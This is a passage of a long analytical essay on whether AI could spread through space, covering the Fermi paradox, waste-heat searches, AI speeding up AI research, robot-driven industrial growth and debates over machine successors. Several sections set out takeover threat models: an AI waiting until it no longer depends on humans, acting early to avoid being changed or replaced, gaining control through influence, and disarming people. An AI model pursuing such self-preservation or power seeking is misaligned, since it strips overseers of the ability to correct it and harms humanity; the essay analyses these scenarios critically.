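When several uncertain factors could explain the silence, observing it mostly changes the estimate of the most uncertain one. Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence lowered their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowered their median estimate of how long civilisations last by half at most. They conclude that the empty sky is very weak evidence about humanity's future.

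The chance that AI expands is one of the later factors. If someone's estimate of it ranges from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the range spans less than three powers of ten, so the empty sky will count almost entirely as evidence that life or intelligence is rare. This reasoning defeats both the reassuring argument that expansion must be impossible because nobody has done it and the gloomy argument that something must destroy every civilisation at about our stage.

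The conclusion depends on the very wide range of values used for the origin of life. De Visscher rejected that range because its lowest values would be untestable, and in his main simulation the universe had no detectable intelligence only 0.13 per cent of the time. In a survey of 521 astrobiologists, 87 per cent agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely. But life may be common while intelligence is rare. Nobody has yet explained how life began on Earth, so keeping the low values seems more justified than ruling them out.

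### Nobody like us arises where expansion has passed

A civilisation like ours could not have evolved on a planet that an AI had dismantled a billion years earlier. Any civilisation that evolves naturally will therefore find its own neighbourhood untouched, whether such neighbourhoods are common or rare.

The effect also hides fast expansion that starts far away. Suppose an AI starts spreading from a galaxy a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from the start of its spread reaches us after a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, its probes arrive only 111 million years later, so observers here have that long to notice it. At half of light speed they have a billion years, and at a tenth they have nine billion. Seeing no expansion is therefore good evidence against slow expanders but not against fast ones.

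Olson estimated the distance to the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018). He assumed that civilisations able to fill a galaxy will often go on to others, since they have the means and the motive. He also assumed that humanity appeared at a fairly typical time among civilisations that arise in untouched galaxies. He modelled 81 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 10 to 90 per cent of light speed. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away to expect to see one, and often much farther. In every scenario with expansion at 90 per cent of light speed, the expected number was below one no matter how far they looked.

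In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues go further and treat humanity's existence at this date as evidence that expanding civilisations exist. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Their model has three parameters: how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" evolution must complete to produce one.

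A hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. Hanson and colleagues use *n* = 6 as their middle estimate, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the far future, which makes humanity look surprisingly early.

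In their explanation, grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline. Anyone who evolves in empty space has to do so before then. Fitting the model to humanity's date and the absence of visible aliens gives these estimates:

- Grabby civilisations appear about once per million galaxies.
- They expand at more than half of light speed.
- They already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume.
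- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- Humanity's descendants would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Half the universe could thus be full of engineering while our sky looks empty. The model doesn't depend on whether the expanders are biological or artificial. If the model is right, no AI from Earth could fill all the space within its reach, because it would run into other expanders after taking at most 30 million galaxies, well under 1 per cent of the roughly 20 billion that light from Earth could reach.

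The evidence for the model is thin. It relies heavily on one fact, when humans appeared, and on the assumption that planets around small, long-lived stars can produce advanced life. If almost none of them can, humanity is not especially early, and there is no early arrival for a deadline to explain. Hanson and colleagues reply that strict limits on habitability assume advanced life must follow a path close to Earth's. That is reasonable, but whether humanity is early still depends on biology that nobody has tested.

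Hanson and colleagues calculate from their model that we should expect another civilisation to have arisen in the Milky Way only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. Someone who thinks our galaxy has had other civilisations should therefore put the chance that any one of them becomes grabby below 1 in 10,000.

### Searching for waste heat

An AI that built Dyson swarms throughout a galaxy would be hard to hide. The swarms would absorb starlight and give off its energy as heat, so the galaxy would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Astronomers can search for this infrared glow without guessing what the swarms are for.

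*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier searches before presenting a new one. In 2015, Griffith and colleagues searched images from the WISE space telescope, and in 2016 Brian Lacki used the Planck satellite's catalogue to look for galaxies hidden entirely behind very cold screens. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) report a more sensitive search using WISE data in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*.

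| Search | Galaxies | Engineering it tested for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues (2015) | About 100,000 | Uses more than 85% of a galaxy's starlight | None found |
| Lacki (2016) | About 3 million | Encloses the whole galaxy and radiates just above the temperature of empty space | None found |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 19,617 | Turns at least 21% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours into heat at about 27°C | In at most 0.016% of galaxies |
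| Curtis and colleagues (2026) | 129 | Uses 25% of a galaxy's starlight | In fewer than 2.6% of galaxies |

The percentages in the last column come from the same formula as before. If a fraction *f* of galaxies had detectable engineering, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*, which is about one in 6,500 for a sample of 19,617 galaxies.

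Dust is the main difficulty, because it also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or a bright central black hole, and they acknowledge that this could remove a galaxy that does emit artificial heat. Including those galaxies hardly changed their limits. Curtis and colleagues object that the method can only set an upper limit on waste heat, because it doesn't separate artificial heat from the glow of dust.

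Their own method fits a model of each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole to its brightness in 24 bands of light. They tested it 1,419 times by adding artificial waste heat to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect a swarm absorbing as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. The model explained the light from all 129 real galaxies without a swarm. This is the most convincing test of individual galaxies so far, but the sample is tiny.

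Even the larger samples cover only our surroundings. Half of the galaxies Huang and colleagues studied are within about 280 million light-years. An AI that had taken one of them would probably have taken its neighbours too, so the 19,617 galaxies are not independent trials. And if grabby civilisations begin once per million galaxies, we should expect a search of 20,000 to find nothing. The searches rule out heavy use of starlight in most nearby galaxies, but they leave the rest of the universe almost untested.

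Astronomers could also miss some kinds of engineering nearby. Curtis and colleagues note that small, dim stars are the natural choice for a lasting energy supply, and such stars contribute little of a galaxy's light. *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (2025) considers structures several times farther out than a galaxy's edge, where the galaxy's radiation is no stronger than the faint microwave glow that fills space. Astronomers might find such a structure only when it passed in front of a distant light source and briefly magnified that light.

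### Would advanced AI stay quiet?

Some writers think that advanced AI is common but has no reason to fill galaxies. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, begins by noting that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. If an AI valued stars in this way, going from one star to a galaxy of 100 billion would be worth about 37 doublings. A second, equal galaxy would add one more, an increase of less than 3 per cent.

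Vallstrom adds that diminishing returns encourage cooperation. A hunter with more meat than she can eat loses little by sharing it, and gains a partner who may feed her later. He expects evolution to favour cooperation among AIs too, and points out that nobody has taken the Solar System apart for raw material.

This describes one kind of AI well, but the evidence comes from people, whose needs are limited. A maximiser that values every paperclip equally would value the second galaxy as much as the first. Vallstrom also assumes that old societies or superintelligences probably exist, and infers their character from the silence. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, there may be no such societies.

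Sergey Popov reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from rationality. He suggests that civilisations will leave major decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that a rational AI would still want backups. Sending one is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of what the backup would save, exceeds the value of the resources used to send it. It could take very little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours.

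Ivliev therefore expects AI to spread, but quietly. It would send small probes that hibernate for long periods, make a limited number of copies and use little energy. No search for waste heat would detect such an expansion. Unlike tiling the universe, it would also leave nearly all the matter in each star system as it was.

Ivliev recognises that quiet probes do not fully explain the silence. If old civilisations had sent them throughout the galaxy, some should be in the Solar System, perhaps on the Moon or among the asteroids. Few people have looked carefully, but Ivliev thinks the most likely reason we have found none is that no civilisation able to send them arose close enough to reach us.

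Any explanation based on restraint also has to apply to almost every AI, because one exception with billions of galaxies to draw on would be enough to create something enormous. Suppose a million AIs have arisen where we could see the results, and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of staying quiet. About 100 would be loud, and the chance of an empty sky would be roughly 4 × 10^−44. For an empty sky to be even 50 per cent likely, each AI's chance of becoming loud would have to be below 1 in 1.4 million.

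Vallstrom answers that all advanced AIs face the same evolutionary pressures and might therefore behave alike. Shared pressures can produce strong tendencies, but on Earth they have rarely eliminated every exception. Enforcement might work better than shared preferences, since a network of quiet AIs could stop a loud one early. But the network would itself have to reach every place where a new AI might arise.

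This objection is much weaker for an AI built on Earth. Restraint explains the empty sky only if nearly every AI in a vast region shows it, but humanity's future in space may depend on only one or a few AIs. So diminishing returns could accurately describe the AI that people eventually build, even if they are a poor solution to the Fermi paradox.

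## What would have to happen on Earth first?

An AI built on Earth would begin on computers that people own, power and repair. Before it could spread through space, humans would have to lose control of it, and it would need an industry that runs without them. These are the third and fourth steps of the argument, and they could come in either order. If humans lost control first, the AI would still need them to run its power stations and chip factories, but it would not if companies had already automated all of industry and had the AI running it.

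People who expect both steps to come quickly base their view on two feedback loops. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and robots build more robots, along with the mines and factories that robots need.

### AI improving AI

The best measurement of AI speeding up its own development was made at Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

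Part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, so none of this amounts to losing control. Staff with access to the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the twofold gain in the company's progress. Those answers came from informal polls and may be too high, but the two figures can both be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten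 months, with six spent on work that AI can do 12 times faster and four spent waiting for experiments to run. With AI, the project takes four and a half months, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He said the details could help others go faster, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

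The fear of a runaway process depends on what happens next. Better AI does research faster, but the remaining problems may also be harder. Let *T* be the time AI takes to double in capability, and let each later doubling take *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total time for all future doublings is

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *r*)

If the first doubling takes 12 months (*T*) and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (*r*), the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. Under the formula, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into five years. Physical limits would end the process long before that, but this result is why people call it an "intelligence explosion". If *r* is 1.2 instead, the next two doublings take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even if AI does all the research.

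A single year of faster progress does not settle which case is real. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data and is not confident in its assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. He also lists ways this might not happen, including the companies deciding to stop.

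### Why better software does not build factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could improve AI: by writing better software, by designing better chips and by producing more chips. Each takes longer to have an effect than the one before it. Improved software can run on existing computers as soon as it is ready, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and a large increase in chip production needs new factories.

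Improvements in software alone could produce a superintelligence that ran in the same data centres and drew on the same power stations as its predecessor. It might know how to build a better chip factory, but people or machines would still have to pour the concrete and install the equipment.

Few robots exist to do this so far. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Production of humanoids was doubling every six months, and at that rate would reach about 16 million a year by 2030, but Epoch AI warns that the rate comes from a tiny and unusual base. Robotic arms are a much older industry, and their production was doubling only every eight years. In the closest historical comparisons, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a sudden rise in demand made production grow 1.4 to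 2.2 times faster.

Better software would still remove one large obstacle. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, notes that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but could not see or think. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under skilled control can do skilled physical work. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also supply that control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

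### Robots building robots

An economy today cannot grow quickly just by building factories, because it would have nobody to work in them. If robots did the work, an economy could build its own workforce. A simple example shows how fast it might then grow. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $120 worth of goods a year. Production uses up $50 of these as materials and energy, and another $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $60 goes into new machines, so the stock grows at a rate *g* of 0.6 a year. Its doubling time is

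ln 2 / *g* = 0.69 / 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years

Binder made the same calculation for about 400 American industries, using government data on what each one buys from the others. The method goes back to von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself. In a longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder added one obstacle at a time. The table shows his growth rates as months per doubling.

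| Obstacles included | Plants run as they do today | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: robots and computing are free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Time to build factories and install equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

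The cost of robots makes little difference because a robot would earn it back quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in about six weeks. These figures also assume the production methods of 2017, which suit human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later estimates that methods better suited to machines would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, if the economy reinvested everything.

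The first doubling would be much slower, because today's economy makes too little of the machinery needed to produce other things. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output, but would be 17 per cent in an economy growing as fast as possible. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation begins, and two more to double again. People would therefore have longer to notice an industrial explosion than an improvement in software, and factories are harder to hide. But Binder doubts that governments would prevent it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't.

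The calculation is a strong argument against the idea that a shortage of metal or factory construction times would keep growth near its present rate. It does not show that full automation is coming. Binder says that current AI is not close to AGI, and that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

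Rapid growth is also easier to achieve than independence. Binder observes that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. But an AI could not do without humans as long as a single essential task still required them. A self-copying probe faces the same problem of closure on a smaller scale.

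Tables of spending by 400 industries can easily miss such a task. They list electronics as a cost, for instance, but don't show whether a machine in a chip factory needs a technician whose skills nobody has written down. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, though probably not one that would prevent fairly fast growth.

One way to watch for independence is to measure how much of the money spent on a product pays for human work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes following each dollar down the whole supply chain and measuring the share that goes to capital, such as machines and buildings, instead of labour. An industry that ran without people would pay nothing for labour at any stage. Even with a capital share of 99 per cent, an industry might depend on people, because the last 1 per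 cent could include the one job that machines could not do.

### Would an AI destroy what it depends on?

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (September 2026) objects that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians, many of which are scarce or fragile. If people cut off the power or the cooling, the machine stops in most scenarios. As Richards and colleagues also argued, a superintelligence would have no reason to destroy support it relied on.

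This argument is convincing for any AI that relies on today's supply chains. However, the same article describes AI as codependent with humanity "at least for the foreseeable future", which leaves open the possibility that the dependence will end. The usual reply is that an AI that depends on people has a reason to wait until machines can run the industry.

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who does not believe in AI doom, describes such a delay in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book. He argues that people are already building AI's data centres, power supplies and chip factories, so a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of them. If it ever wanted to, it could wait a century while they built robots to run the factories. The AI would not have to organise any of this. According to Binder, companies and governments would automate industry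 for profit and military strength, even if every AI involved did exactly as they asked.

A patient maximiser that waited a century would lose only about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The greater risk to it would be that people changed or replaced it in the meantime. If there were a 1 per cent chance of this every year, the AI would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century with its goals intact. It might therefore act before it was ready, and fail. The years in which AI still depends on humans are therefore useful to them, provided that they spend that time finding out what goals their AI systems have.

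An AI that needs technicians has to keep them alive but doesn't have to obey them, so its dependence also protects people's lives better than it protects their control. According to Live Science, AI is more likely to gain control through influence than through killer robots. People under its influence could keep running its power stations. Control might also pass to AI gradually, through the institutions that adopt it.

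### Why wouldn't it just leave?

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why an AI with its own industry would bother with Earth, a small reservoir of matter and energy in a Solar System full of asteroids, planets and moons. A machine able to defeat humanity could presumably build in space, where nearly everything is unclaimed. Stock adds that AI has no use for a warm, wet planet and does best in a cold vacuum.

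These are good reasons to expand into space, but not to spare Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to Tipler that an AI could use both. It would start on Earth, where the factories already are, and heat would be a problem almost at once. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Ten doublings, which would take a decade at one per year, would raise that to about an eighth of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. If the energy came from nuclear reactors or from space, the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 10°C.

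The same limit would give an AI a strong reason to move its industry off Earth, and it might do so early. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury begins with only one square kilometre of solar panels. Whether people survived would then depend on how much the AI built on Earth before it left, and on what it did with the Sun.

In 2024 Yudkowsky addressed the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He imagined a Dyson swarm that surrounded the Sun and asked what it would cost to leave a gap for Earth. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Earth, with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of it:

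π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compared sparing this share to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who wants it. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would not give up even this much energy, because it could use the energy for its own goal.

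The swarm would actually lose somewhat more sunlight than this. Light reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to keep a much wider path clear, covering about one part in 70,000 of its area. With that gap, collecting the six hours of sunlight that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need would take only about 0.3 seconds longer. Leaving Earth's matter alone would mean giving up a larger share, about 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets.

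Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument that Earth would be safe simply because space is big. An AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. But because it would give up so little, even a very weak reason to spare Earth would be enough.

### Reasons to spare Earth

An AI might care slightly about people. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post accepted that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would take Earth's sunlight, but disputed whether it would have no concern at all. If it valued humanity's survival at more than one part in 2.2 billion of what it could do with all the Sun's energy, leaving Earth its sunlight would be worth the lost energy. Today's models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so some trace of concern for people seems plausible.

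An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not give any of them a good life, just as giving region B some value did not protect it in the Bit Universe. An AI that wanted humans to exist could keep a few thousand of them in a small enclosure and use the rest of the planet. To protect people as they are now, it would have to care about what they want.

Kornetzke suggests that humans and a superintelligence could also coexist through exchange. Plants and fungi have traded nutrients for hundreds of millions of years without caring about each other. Economics offers some support, since trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 tools in an hour, while a person can make one chip or five tools. If they trade one of the AI's chips for three of the person's tools, the AI gets three tools for a chip that took it as long to make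 as one tool. The person gets a chip for three tools, when making the chip would have taken as long as making five.

But an agent like the one Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force. If a field feeds people whose work is worth 5 to the AI, and machines on the same field would produce 100, the AI gains more by taking the field. Binder recalls that horses worked the fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary. To keep the AI trading, people would need to own something it could not easily make or seize. Kornetzke suggests the living world, which holds information built up over four billion years. A curious AI might value the living world highly, but it might also be satisfied with a copy of the information.

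Caution is a more self-interested reason for a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. Kornetzke asks why it would risk fighting more than eight billion people over one inhabited rock. The sunlight figure strengthens his point. If the AI could have everything else without a fight, taking Earth's light would increase its solar energy by one part in 2.2 billion. On average, it would lose more from a war with even a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it than it would gain from the light.

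This works only if leaving people alone is safer than fighting them. People who remained free could attack the AI's machines or build a second superintelligence with different goals, which might compete for the whole reachable universe. The AI would weigh that danger against the danger of a war, and Earth's sunlight would hardly affect its decision. Kornetzke points out that it would also have options between war and peace, including negotiation, deterrence and making itself impossible to control. A cautious AI might therefore take away people's ability to threaten it and let them live. Humanity would survive such a takeover, but the AI would decide what happened to the rest of the Solar System.

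## Would such an expansion be a catastrophe?

If an AI left people alive on Earth and took everything else, most of those who fear the scenario would still call it a catastrophe. Others accept that machines may inherit the universe, and some would welcome it. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they are answering different questions. They may be asking whether humans survive, whether the machines that succeed them have experiences, or whether anything those machines do has value. The answers can differ, since humans could live on in a reserve while unfeeling machines filled the galaxy, or die out and leave behind machines with rich and happy lives.

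### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea of machine heirs in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot* (1999), he used the phrase "children of our minds" for intelligent machines that learn our skills and share our goals and values.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes how the inheritance might happen. In his scenario, robots do nearly all the work by about 2050, and taxes on automated companies pay everyone a pension. Humans keep the vote, and laws built into the companies' software remove any motive to cheat. Anyone who wants to become far more than human must give up their legal status and leave Earth. In space, these former humans and the divisions left behind by failed companies redesign themselves as they like. Moravec calls them all "Exes" and compares their world to pond water under a microscope, except that the beings in it can be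 as large as planets.

Moravec's forecast is harsher than the phrase "mind children" suggests. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and he thinks this may be the usual fate of humans who wait too long before leaving Earth. He expects Exes to stay fairly decent, because a good reputation is valuable to beings who live forever and remember everyone they deal with. That would protect pensioners on Earth less than those with something to trade, and he also expects the built-in laws to lose their importance in space, where no human voters maintain them.

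Robin Hanson, the economist behind the model of grabby civilisations, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that even very strange AIs would be our descendants, and that an instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake. He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his account, developers are now giving AIs a tendency to express and value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass the same traits on to the later ones they help to build.

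Hanson compares his opponents to someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because space is bigger, so the people there would one day dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. He replies that before anyone has left, there is no rival group to be hostile to, only different kinds of descendants. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change", made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

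He is right that strangeness alone is a poor objection. Even without AI, the customs and morals of people a million years from now would probably shock us, and hardly anyone calls that a catastrophe. His appeal to evolution is weaker. Natural selection also favours having as many children as possible, yet people who use contraception are not making a mistake. Parents can love their children and still object to being killed by them. If there were good evidence that space settlers would destroy Earth, it would be sensible to take precautions before the first ship left.

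Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks succession will happen whether people like it or not. He gave four reasons in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025):

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
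3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. This is milder than it sounds, because augmented humans could inherit the future without an AI takeover. He also sees a larger change. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which produce new minds without understanding how they work, whereas engineers will understand the minds they design. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life, and says people can choose whether to feel pride or horror. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

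Patel accepted all four premises but pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship would be no reason to hand power to a generation of them. He suggested that people should treat AI as good parents treat children, teaching it honesty and integrity without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on, but said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. An AI takeover would, by definition, be imposed. Today's AI also doesn't fit well with his picture of design, because developers train models without fully understanding how they work.

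The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports another of Sutton's arguments, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. If AIs can be harmed, this is a serious objection to some ways of controlling them, but not to choosing their goals carefully in the first place.

### Following the universe

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want succession to happen sooner. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the movement's founders, begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and disperse it as heat. The notes present life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency, and urge people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding it up. The founders have no particular allegiance to biology, and expect intelligence to need other materials to reach the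 stars.

Even if the physics is right, the fact that a tendency is natural is not a reason to help it along. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Tiling would also meet the physical standard, since a Dyson swarm captures as much sunlight when it powers squiggle factories as when it powers cities. The founders also speak of spreading "the light of consciousness" to the stars, so their case depends on the further claim that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones.

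A Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls the acceptance of machine successors a niche position with influential believers. Its example is Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and that people can ease the pain by seeing their replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may explain why the view spreads, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

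### What would be lost with humanity?

Killing eight billion people who want to live would be a terrible wrong, whatever came after them. Philosophers also ask why it matters that humanity continues beyond the people now alive. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes two common answers. Some philosophers point to the enormous number of flourishing lives the future could contain. Others think humanity itself is valuable and that people should conserve it.

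If flourishing lives are what matter, conscious machines that succeeded us could provide them, perhaps in greater numbers than humans ever would. But if humanity is worth conserving for its own sake, no number of happy machines could replace it, just as a new cathedral does not replace an old one.

People could also disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe for humans to survive without power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence with a large enough lead could keep humanity alive, and even flourishing within its allotted resources. Someone who mainly wants to conserve humanity might find this tolerable, but for someone who counts flourishing lives, it could lose almost everything that matters, because humans would have one star and the 20 billion galaxies within reach might contain no lives.

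### Would anybody be there?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society far more complex and technologically advanced than ours in which no being is conscious or has any welfare that matters. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". He thought competition between digital minds could lead to such a society. If feelings and leisure use computing power without increasing output, minds that have them may lose to minds that don't.

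The accelerationists, by contrast, expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones, because they think consciousness emerges once intelligence passes a certain scale. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical review of the movement, identifies this as a central point of disagreement.

Nate Soares agrees with Bostrom in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), written with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. Soares suspects that human consciousness was an accident of evolution. He imagines a time machine that performs random actions and resets time unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. An onlooker would see it launch self-copying probes and defend its factories as if it had a plan, although nothing in it thinks or feels.

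The example shows that a process can achieve a complicated result without being conscious. But the time machine succeeds only because it can try again without limit. A real AI would have to plan with limited computing power, and that might require something closer to awareness. Soares is about 90 per cent confident that if hundreds of superintelligences were built at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. No established theory of consciousness supports his figure or the accelerationists' confidence. The accelerationists have more to prove, however, because their argument requires consciousness to give an advantage that no unconscious process can match.

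It is also unclear whether an unconscious civilisation would be worthless. Soares thinks people might come to value a race of crystals without feelings if it had a strange culture and a fascinating history. In an interview introduced by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen goes further. He suggests that any being with real desires can be benefited or harmed, and that desire may not require experience. If its goals count as real desires, even an unconscious squiggle-maker might then benefit from achieving them, but it would still be only one beneficiary even if it filled many galaxies.

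### Why most goals might produce nothing of value

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Human values have many parts, and he thinks that losing just one could ruin the rest. He gives three examples of minds that have nearly all of them:

- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
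- A mind that values feelings, but not what they are about, always feels that it has just made a discovery or helped a friend, and never does either.
- A mind that values everything except experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

An AI cannot do science without trying new things, so it would need some substitute for boredom. But Yudkowsky argues that most maximisers would explore only while exploring improved their results, and then repeat the best option they had found. Suppose an AI has a squiggle factory within 0.1 per cent of the best that physics allows. All further experiments together could improve its output by only about 0.1 per cent, so the AI would soon stop experimenting and build copies of the factory.

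Tiling is therefore the worst case for those who welcome machine successors. Moravec looks forward to an ecology richer than Earth's, Hanson to spectacular new kinds of minds, and the accelerationists to constant experiment. Tiling would provide none of this, because it only copies one structure. A galaxy of identical squiggles contains hardly more variety than a single squiggle, just as a million copies of a book contain hardly more information than one copy. Telling critics to be more open to strange minds is no defense of tiling, since Yudkowsky and Soares already say that they would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange minds, and Soares hopes to befriend conscious machines.

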